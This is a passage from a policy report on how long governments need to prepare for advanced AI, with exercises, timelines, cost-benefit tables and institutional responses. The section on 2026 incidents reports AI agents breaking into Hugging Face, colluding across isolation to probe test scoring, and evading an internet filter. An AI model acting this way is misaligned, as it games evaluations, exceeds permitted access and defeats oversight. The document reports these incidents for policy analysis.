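Another scenario, Two Moonshots, is more relevant to lead time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs in which players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed that it had already reached AGI and asked for government support.

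Players had to judge whether the claims were true and how much time they had. Their answers on time depended on how they defined AGI, and they disagreed about what even a 12-month warning meant. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive steps that would require bypassing normal government procedures.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, that simulated a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, much of which would also be useful in an ordinary pandemic.

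European officials had similar difficulties. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose development the players' own government had funded. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had no reliable way to assess the model and depended on the developer's account of the risks. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. In the second half, a rival model with few safeguards became freely available, and pressure on the first developer no longer solved the problem.

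Two hours is short for an exercise, and only 17 of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs were current or former government principals or staff. The rest were analysts. The third run had no principals and nine junior analysts. Most of these exercises also begin when the crisis does, so they can show what officials would wish they had prepared, but not whether those officials would have funded it two years earlier.

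### Games that run for years

The simulation game Intelligence Rising comes closer to testing that. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 people. Two teams play governments, normally those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort, some of which it can keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI.

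In most of the simulation games, companies moved faster than governments could plan for. Governments usually reacted to problems instead of anticipating them, and even their early measures were often too weak for what came next. Sometimes a government acted firmly at the start and then lost interest. Companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it in private. Teams constantly spied on each other and secretly broke agreements. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the side that was ahead.

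The game's rules caused some of these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and a government with two actions a turn can't do much. Still, players could have used those actions for foresight and regulation, and most did so too late, even though at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the moves and wrote up the results. They completed a written record for only 17 of the games, so the evidence from the others depends largely on memory.

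The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. Players took parts such as the US president, the head of an AI company, China's leaders and the AI systems themselves. In the published scenario, an American company finds signs that its AI is deceiving it and has to decide whether to slow down, with China close behind. This resembles the races in Intelligence Rising, but it is weak confirmation because the project chose a starting position that matched its own forecasts, then used the games to help turn those forecasts into a story.

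Simulation games cannot give the real probability of an outcome, however many are played. Even if 30 out of 43 games had ended in disaster, that would not mean the real chance was 70%, because the same few people chose the rules and many of the players came from the same circles. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll usually determines whether the final AI is safe.

Players also risk nothing. Someone playing a chief executive can halt a product without losing a fortune, and someone playing a president doesn't have to win an election. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. Real leaders might be more careful or more reckless than players.

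Exercises are much better at finding gaps. If no player knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre, the government can check whether anyone else does. Crimson Contagion found real gaps of this kind, and they were still there a few months later. Smith and colleagues want to rerun Robot Insurgency with some of the gaps filled, for example by giving players a quick way to identify the attacker. If groups with that ability still can't agree on a response, they need something else more than a faster investigation.

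## What can be prepared, how long it takes and when to begin

Players in the simulation exercises repeatedly tried to use capabilities their governments did not have, such as an independent way to assess an AI model. These take anywhere from weeks to most of a decade to build. The preparation times below are measured from the formal proposal or order to the day the measure starts working, so for laws they include legislative negotiations.

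### Testing models before release

A testing body tries to find out what a model can do, for example whether it can help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Governments usually set up such bodies, and companies supply the unreleased models. The testers have to be working before the capability date.

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million to spend. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute published its first test results for leading models in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement.

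Britain moved this fast partly because it didn't pass a law. Companies gave the institute access voluntarily and could withdraw it. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that earlier American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other leading companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

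On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave officials 60 days to design a test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access. Under the scheme, developers can let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence, according to its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

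A review in the last 30 days before release comes after the capability date, when the company's own staff may have used the model for months. The review can still protect the public from a bad release, but it does little about theft or an accident inside the company. The order also lets developers approach the government about models still under development, which would help if they did so early.

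The European Union chose binding rules, which took much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU. The dates in the table come from the Council, the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
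| Member states agree their position | December 2022 | 1 year 7 months |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

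High-risk systems include software that helps decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. Their makers were supposed to comply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of these duties by 16 months. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to national authorities that were slow to start work. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

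The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. A fairer starting point is therefore the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made the need for such rules obvious. From then, the EU took three years and eight months to get enforceable rules, even though it already had a draft law to put them in.

### Emergency plans and incident reports

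An emergency plan sets out who is in charge, who may order a data centre to disconnect and how to reach the companies at night. A reporting system gives the government information about accidents and near misses, so the plan can be based on real cases. Governments and AI companies have to build both together, and they need them before the capability date because even an unreleased system can cause an accident.

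Without an established procedure, governments and AI companies could lose weeks in an emergency. In 2026, the American government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Neither side had a procedure to follow, and Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks to release the models.

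A plan is quick to write. In July 2016 President Obama ordered a national plan for responding to major cyberattacks, and the Department of Homeland Security had it ready in about six months. Officials also need to practise a plan, because having one in writing doesn't ensure that they can carry it out.

A legal duty to report takes longer. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. Illinois's SB 315 also provides for audits, which begin in 2028. Auditing presumably takes longer to start than reporting because somebody first has to decide what a good audit is and find people who can do one.

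### Income support, retraining and taxes

Legislatures, benefit offices and tax authorities have to build the protections for displaced workers. These need to work by the date of social change.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a plan for the United States with three levels of response, triggered mainly by the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the plan would fund training tied to particular employers, top up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs, and give more Americans investment accounts. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and support people who have used up their benefits. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government would have to replace many people's incomes for years and find new taxes to pay for it. Anthropic names some candidates, including taxes on capital gains and AI use, but doesn't yet advocate any.

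The accounts should be opened before a trigger is met, because the money needs time to grow. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to $1,050 after one year, $1,158 after three and $1,629 after ten. With a short lead time, an account is little more than a slow way to hand out cash, so Anthropic wants to open the accounts before any disruption appears.

How fast a government can pay people depends on what it has already built. In March 2020 Britain announced that it would cover most of the wages of workers whose employers had nothing for them to do. Employers could claim the money a month later, because the tax office already collected pay records for nearly every employee. In the United States, many states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems. Anthropic reports that these systems could not keep up with the number of claims, took months to handle emergency extensions and made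 billions of dollars in improper payments.

Better software would solve only part of this. *The American Rescue Plan and the Future of the Safety Net*, in the Yale Law Journal, argues that American unemployment insurance failed many families by design, because officials had created obstacles to make people give up their claims. Removing those obstacles is a political decision.

Building a new benefit system takes even longer. The British government announced Universal Credit, which merges six older benefits, in 2010. It hoped to finish in 2017 but later moved the date for transferring the last claimants to 2026.

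Taxes matter because most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital, and the government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income. It collects 18 + 6 = 24. If AI raises output to 120 but workers' share of it falls to 30%, the government collects 10.8 + 12.6 = 23.4. Tax revenue has fallen although the economy has grown by a fifth, at a time when many more people need help.

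Critics disagree about how much of this should be specific to AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that nobody knows which jobs will go. A special subsidy for radiologists would be wasted if their jobs turned out to be safe. It recommends unemployment insurance that expands automatically in any slump. A commentary from AEI, a conservative American think tank, opposes any new programme, because the extent of job losses is unknown and one pandemic scheme had widespread fraud. Neither objection rules out repairing the existing system, which would also help in an ordinary recession.

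### Security for models and critical systems

AI companies have to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a stolen copy works as well as the original. Hospitals, banks, utilities and government offices have to protect their own systems against attackers who use AI. Both jobs need to be well advanced before the capability date.

Trump's June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Thirty days may be enough to set up an office, but the repairs take much longer. In May 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to adopt a stricter design, in which systems keep checking who is using them. The agencies had until September 2024, three years and four months after the order, to meet the main goals.

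AI can shorten this work, since defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws. The Federal Register text calls for officials to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to such tools, including the strongest models where appropriate, though those organisations would still need someone to install the fixes.

### International channels and public information

Before the capability date, governments need a way to ask each other whether an AI accident is an attack. A hotline is easy to set up once governments want one. After the Cuban missile crisis persuaded them to, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and opened it ten weeks later. Creating an institution with inspectors is harder. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957.

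The public needs reliable information by the deployment date at the latest. Governments commissioned the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by independent scientists, in November 2023 and received the full version 14 months later. Negele (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, proposes a similar report on how Europe should prepare for AGI. The report would ideally be finished within six months, because AGI may be near and a longer process would leave less time to act on the findings.

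Labels on AI-generated material also help, now that people in Turing tests can't reliably pick out the machine. Under the AI Act, companies whose systems were on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to start marking what those systems generate, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That deadline falls more than five and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

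### What fits into one, three or ten years

The last three columns show whether each measure would be ready if a government formally proposed it on the day of the warning. The lead time is the time until the date in the second column.

| Measure and example | Must precede | Time taken | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage support through existing payroll records (Britain) | Social change | 1 month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
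| Hotline (Washington–Moscow) | Capability | 10 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency plan (US, cyberattacks) | Capability | 6 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary testing body (Britain) | Capability | 13 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public scientific report (international) | Deployment | 14 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incident-reporting law (New York) | Capability | 22 months | No | Yes | Yes |
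| Security overhaul (US agencies) | Capability | 3 years 4 months | No | No | Yes |
| International agency (atomic energy) | Capability | 3 years 7 months | No | No | Yes |
| Enforceable rules for general-purpose models (EU) | Capability | 5 years 3 months | No | No | Yes |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk uses (EU) | Deployment | 6 years 7 months | No | No | Yes |
| New benefit system (Britain) | Social change | Over 15 years | No | No | No |

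These examples are not a random sample, and governments can act faster when they are frightened. The wage scheme was an emergency measure, while the EU negotiated for years with no deadline. But the slow measures needed agreement between many parties or changes to many old systems, and spending more money would only partly shorten that work.

With one year, a government can write plans, open communication lines and pay people through systems it already has. It can also start a testing body, which might be partly working by the end of the year. With three years, it can also pass a simple law. The enforceable European rules are the closest thing in the table to real control over AI companies, and they fit only in the ten-year column. At the EU's pace, a government that wanted such rules ready by the end of 2029 needed to propose them by September 2024.

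### Measures that don't depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues divide measures into those worth taking on any timeline and those that make sense only on some. Their first group includes technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and even if it came from a method nobody uses today. The second group includes imposing strict safety requirements right away, which makes sense only if human-level AI will arrive soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it will arrive later.

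*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar position on American security policy. It recommends measures that help avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win the race to AGI or slow its development.

This is a sensible way to choose where to start, but it doesn't determine how much to spend. A testing body counts as useful on any timeline whether it has 20 staff or 2,000, but if AGI is thirty years away, only the smaller one is easy to justify. The measures in this group also take different amounts of time to prepare. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their proposals would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and advise starting with those that governments can carry out quickly.

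### Proposals from researchers

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling AI at its source will get harder as the cost of building a given system falls and more people can build one. They conclude that society also has to adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. For example, a fraudster might clone a relative's voice to ask for money. A law against cloning voices without permission aims to prevent this use, a bank that delays unusual transfers defends against it, and a fund that repays victims repairs the damage. Most of this work falls to banks, police and schools, which can begin without access to an AI laboratory.

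Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed a timetable for this work in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the first company reaches a dangerous capability and when nearly everyone can. Ho and Besiroglu's study of algorithms found that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, the cost of training a model with the dangerous capability would fall from $100 million to $1 million in about four and a half years, or sooner if chips get cheaper.

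The buffer's advantage over every forecast is that it starts from an event that has already happened. Four and a half years is enough time for most of the preparations in the table. But a thief who steals the weights, or a company that publishes them, can end the buffer in a day. The buffer also doesn't protect against the company that has the capability first, or against a system that its own makers can't control.

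### Proposals from companies

In April 2026 OpenAI published twenty proposals and summarised them in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. They include cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption passes a set threshold, a public fund that gives every citizen a share of AI's profits, audits for the few most dangerous models, joint plans for containing an AI system that is out of control, and a global network of AI institutes. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas early and exploratory, and offers research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credit for OpenAI's software.

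Two other items on the list would directly help OpenAI's business: a "right to AI", which treats access to AI as essential infrastructure, and a faster expansion of the electricity grid. Tech Policy Press objects that the plan uses the needs of underserved communities to argue for energy projects whose costs those communities often bear. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) warns that such plans tie business and government together and encourage cartels. Neither objection counts against the containment plans or the incident reports, which would impose duties on OpenAI more than they would help its business.

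In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body for the most advanced models. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* bases the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the funding. Laboratories would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, the most advanced models would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the situation became serious enough.

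Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026, less than six months away, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). FINRA's predecessor registered in 1939, about a year after Congress allowed such bodies, and it didn't have to invent tests for a new technology. Fortune (2026) reported support from several technology executives, including the heads of Microsoft and its AI division, so a voluntary version could perhaps start quickly.

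Google would help pay for the body, which would at first consult laboratories like Google's about the tests. But Hassabis includes safeguards, such as independent experts on the board and secret tests that the body would later write itself. Axios reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would be harder for companies to influence, but if the AI Act is any guide, it would take years longer to set up. A government worried about a short lead time could start with the body Hassabis proposes and write the law for the agency while that body is running.

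### The trouble with early and late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

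The EU's AI Act ran into the problems of regulating both early and late. The Commission wrote its proposal early and left out general-purpose models, the kind that mattered most two years later. By the time the EU had rules for those models, hundreds of millions of people were using them.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and Richard Danzig's advice to military planners is similar. This works well when each harm is small and people learn from it. If human-level AI causes one very large loss, it may be too late to correct much afterwards.

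### What preparation is worth

Suppose human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving within the period, and its arrival would cause a loss of 1,000. Suppose also that preparation costs 20 and would avert 30% of that loss. Without preparation, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. With preparation, it is 0.1 × 700 = 70, plus the 20 spent on preparing, or 90 in total. Preparing saves 10 on average, even though there is a 90% chance that AI won't arrive in the period and the money will seem wasted.

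Preparation is worthwhile when the chance of arrival × the loss × the share of the loss averted exceeds the cost. Here the product is 30 and the cost is 20. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Number | If it is halved | If it is doubled | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival (10%) | Preparing costs 5 more than it saves | Preparing saves 40 | 6.7% |
| Loss (1,000) | Preparing costs 5 more than it saves | Preparing saves 40 | 667 |
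| Share averted (30%) | Preparing costs 5 more than it saves | Preparing saves 40 | 20% |
| Cost (20) | Preparing saves 20 | Preparing costs 10 more than it saves | 30 |

Forecasters argue mostly about the chance of arrival, but the share of harm that preparation would avert matters just as much and has been studied far less. Small errors in the two estimates also compound. If the chance is 8% instead of 10% and preparation averts 24% instead of 30%, the benefit falls to 19.2 and no longer justifies preparing.

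The calculation should also include preparation time. If the measure takes a third of the period to build, and AI is equally likely to arrive at any point in that period, there is a one-in-three chance that AI arrives before the measure works. The benefit then falls from 30 to 20, which only just covers the cost.

Waiting can be better than either choice, but only under one condition. Suppose the 10% chance of arrival consists of a 2% chance in the first year and an 8% chance later, and that preparation works as soon as the government pays for it.

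| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never prepare | 100 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then prepare | 95.6 |
| Prepare now | 90 |
| Wait a year, learn for certain whether AI is coming, prepare only if it is | 77.6 |

Waiting is better if a reliable sign appears in time, because the government then saves 20 in the great majority of cases where it needs no preparation. If no sign appears, waiting only adds to the cost. People who disagree about when to start are therefore often disagreeing about whether a reliable sign will appear early enough for the measure in question.

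A calculation like this can also justify almost anything. A loss of one million with a 0.01% chance of arrival gives the same benefit of 30, and nobody can tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% chance. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to the common argument that being unprepared is always worse than being overprepared. The method is most useful where the estimates come from something observable, such as how long hospitals took to recover from past cyberattacks.

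### The case against starting early

Early rules can protect the companies that already lead. An audit that costs $5 million is negligible for a company with billions in revenue but may bankrupt a start-up. Sarma and colleagues add that rules could also discourage developers from publishing their models openly, which would leave power with a few laboratories. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, which partly answers this objection. However, a start-up that reached the frontier would face the full cost at once.

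Rules can also be wrong, and they are hard to remove once people have built careers on complying with them. A badly written security rule could keep defenders from using the AI tools they need. A government that spends money on a distant danger also has less for present ones, and nobody will measure how much research goes undone.

These harms belong in the comparison above. If preparation costs 20 in public money and the harms add another 15, the total of 35 exceeds the benefit of 30. The objection is strongest against detailed rules for particular systems and weak against an emergency plan or a hotline.

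Narayanan and Kapoor reach a related conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing for resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it, over keeping powerful AI in a few hands. A model that writes an email has no information about whether the sender is a marketing department or a fraudster, so they think the better defences act after the email is sent, such as filters on email accounts. Restricting AI to a few companies also creates single points of failure. If one of those companies makes a mistake or has its model stolen, nobody else has had practice in dealing with the consequences.

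Resilience suits a government that doesn't trust any forecast, because it helps against ordinary attackers today. But it assumes that society survives each incident well enough to learn from it. A society that can recover from a thousand small losses may not recover from a single loss of the same total size, and better email filters don't help much against a system that has escaped its makers' control. Even people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about sudden change would lose little by also paying for an emergency plan.

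### Triggers and fixed dates

A government can tie a measure to a date or to an event. A date is easy to check, and companies know when they have to be ready, but it stays the same whatever happens in AI. For example, a law set to start in 2028 will not start earlier if human-level AI arrives in 2027.

When the EU postponed the high-risk duties, the Commission first suggested that they begin once the technical standards were ready, with a final deadline in case the standards never came. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around those more easily, although the EU's earlier delays give them some reason to expect another.

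Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. But they warn against triggers that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations, mastered tests that researchers meant to stay difficult for years, and gained users at record speed, yet none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people argue about what a result means once it arrives.

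That history is weaker evidence against triggers than it looks, because no government had promised to act when an AI passed a bar exam. Triggers written into law have a better but still mixed record. Since 1970 the United States has had a programme that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can act late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass additional emergency extensions.

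A trigger also has to come early enough for the response to be ready in time. American unemployment took eighteen months to rise from 5% to 10% in 2008 and 2009, but in 2020 it rose from 4.4% to 14.8% in one month. A state that began to modernise its benefit system when unemployment reached 10% would have been far too late in both cases. That trigger is much better suited to sending out money through a system that already works.

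Preparation for slow measures therefore needs a fixed start date, while the trigger can determine when the measures take effect. A legislature could, for example, fund auditors from next year and require audits from 2028 or from the day a laboratory reports that AI does more than half of its research, whichever comes first. Companies would know the latest date audits could begin, and audits could still begin sooner if AI advanced faster than the law's drafters expected. The auditors would have to be ready early, and in some years they would have little to do.

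## What institutions have done with the warnings so far

Few governments or companies have tied their preparations for AI to a date or trigger agreed in advance. Between 2023 and late 2026, most acted after events such as a surprising product release, an accident or a move by a rival. The main exception is an American defence law on AGI, which deals with systems more advanced than any that existed when Congress passed it.

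### From Bletchley to the United Nations

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, Britain announced the first international summit on AI safety. About a week earlier, the heads of several leading laboratories had signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At the summit, held that November at Bletchley Park, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but gave no date for human-level AI. The timing suggests that ChatGPT, which anyone could try, did more than any forecast to bring them together.

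Britain launched its AI testing institute at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which reached its second edition in 2026. The report gives rival governments a shared account of the evidence but doesn't require them to act on it. Later summits focused less on safety. In February 2025 the French hosts devoted much of the Paris summit to investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement.

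The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI, both limited to non-military uses. A separate expert panel had already studied AGI for a council of former General Assembly presidents, which has no authority over member states. In 2025 that panel recommended a global observatory, a certification system, a treaty and a study of a possible UN agency for AGI. Even if governments had treated the agency idea as a formal proposal, an agency set up at the pace of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not open until December 2028.

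In July 2026, Jerome Glenn, the futurist who chaired that panel, talked about progress towards a UN-brokered agreement and quiet moves by the United States and China towards joint regulation. Di Berardo (2026), in *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society*, reports that Glenn thought the time left to act might be running out rapidly. Glenn has campaigned for such an agreement and runs the organisation that published the article, so this is an advocate's account of the talks. In September, according to the Associated Press, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks. The council can bind member states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

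### A Pentagon committee for AGI

In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced U.S. Senate bill *S. 2604* (2025) to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Congress renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and put it into the annual defence law, which took effect that December. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

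The law gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Members must develop a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including AGI. They must also study the technology's forecast path, adversaries' efforts to reach AGI, how to defend against it, and how commanders could override an AI system. They must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public.

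This is the clearest case of a government responding to a forecast. Rivalry also played a part, since the law covers adversaries' progress towards AGI. Senator Jim Banks stressed competition with China when he wrote to the defence secretary about the committee in March, according to his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026).

It is much less clear that the committee has done anything. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by 30 June showing that it existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so the lack of material is only weak evidence of inactivity. But Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget, and the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik et al. worry that its busy members will pass the work to subordinates who have less power to settle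 disagreements.

One of those members is the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley. Six weeks after the deadline for setting up the committee, he gave a House subcommittee his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). It covers drones, data centres and faster contracts but mentions neither AGI nor the committee, possibly because the hearing was about the armed forces' current science and technology.

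His office has had trouble with easier tasks. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), government auditors found that the office had filled only three of its ten posts for overseeing responsible use of AI. Of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. A council for sharing solutions did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. Over roughly the same period the Pentagon adopted AI very quickly, which suggests that it can move fast when its leaders make something a priority. In September, Stanley said that up to two million people a week were using its AI platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 users of AI before the platform launched.

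The same defence law requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. Officials have until June 2027 to design it and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the definition of a major system excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems still in research, which could include the most powerful ones. The excluded systems matter most at the capability date, when few people have access to them. The steering committee closes on 31 December 2027. Lifland and his co-authors forecast that AI may already be able to automate all white-collar work by then.

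### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. It dropped that promise in a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

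Competition is the obvious explanation for the change, since the new condition is about competitors. A reasonable argument for it is that if the most careful company stops while others continue, less careful companies take the lead and the public may be no safer. But the original promise was one of the few triggers that companies had set for themselves in advance, and Anthropic removed it while AI was improving quickly. Governments can't rely on a trigger that a company can rewrite when keeping it becomes expensive.

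The new policy replaced Anthropic's promise to stop with a requirement to produce regular risk reports. METR later used these reports to check what Anthropic was telling the public.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

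In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players also learned only after a week that AI agents were behind an attack. The real case caused far less harm, but it suggests that RAND's designers were fair to withhold the attacker's identity.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training, deployment-focused reinforcement learning, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers six days later. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its models, halted outside tests of their hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

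OpenAI responded faster to a second incident. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and within five days it said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Reuters reported that by 28 September OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

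Incidents led to most of these pauses, and a test result led to the shelved release. The pauses show that a company can stop work quickly when it wants to. But a two-week pause adds at most two weeks to the lead time, and only if the company that pauses would otherwise have reached human-level AI first. Even the measure with the shortest known preparation time, Britain's wage scheme, took a month to prepare.

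The American government was also working with AI companies on safety measures in August, but it kept them secret. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Secrecy can stop attackers from learning about defences, but it prevents hospitals and state governments from planning around them.

### The call to slow down and the case against it

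People inside the industry also pressed for a slowdown, including employees in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* quotes its central demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Eleven days later, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place.

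A slowdown would also benefit companies that already have leading models, because rivals would find it harder to overtake them. Amodei may still be right, but this is a good reason to have outsiders check that everyone slows down.

President Trump rejected the idea. He called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that China would benefit from American restrictions. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Stanley said that slowing down would be "unilateral disarmament". The defence secretary had put it more strongly in an official memo in January, accepting "that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

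On this view, falling behind China is one of the dangers a government has to prepare for. If the United States is a year ahead, it loses its whole lead by stopping for a year while China continues. This is a strong argument against a pause by one country, but a much weaker one against a pause that both countries agree to and can verify. It is not an argument against emergency plans or incident reports, which slow development very little.

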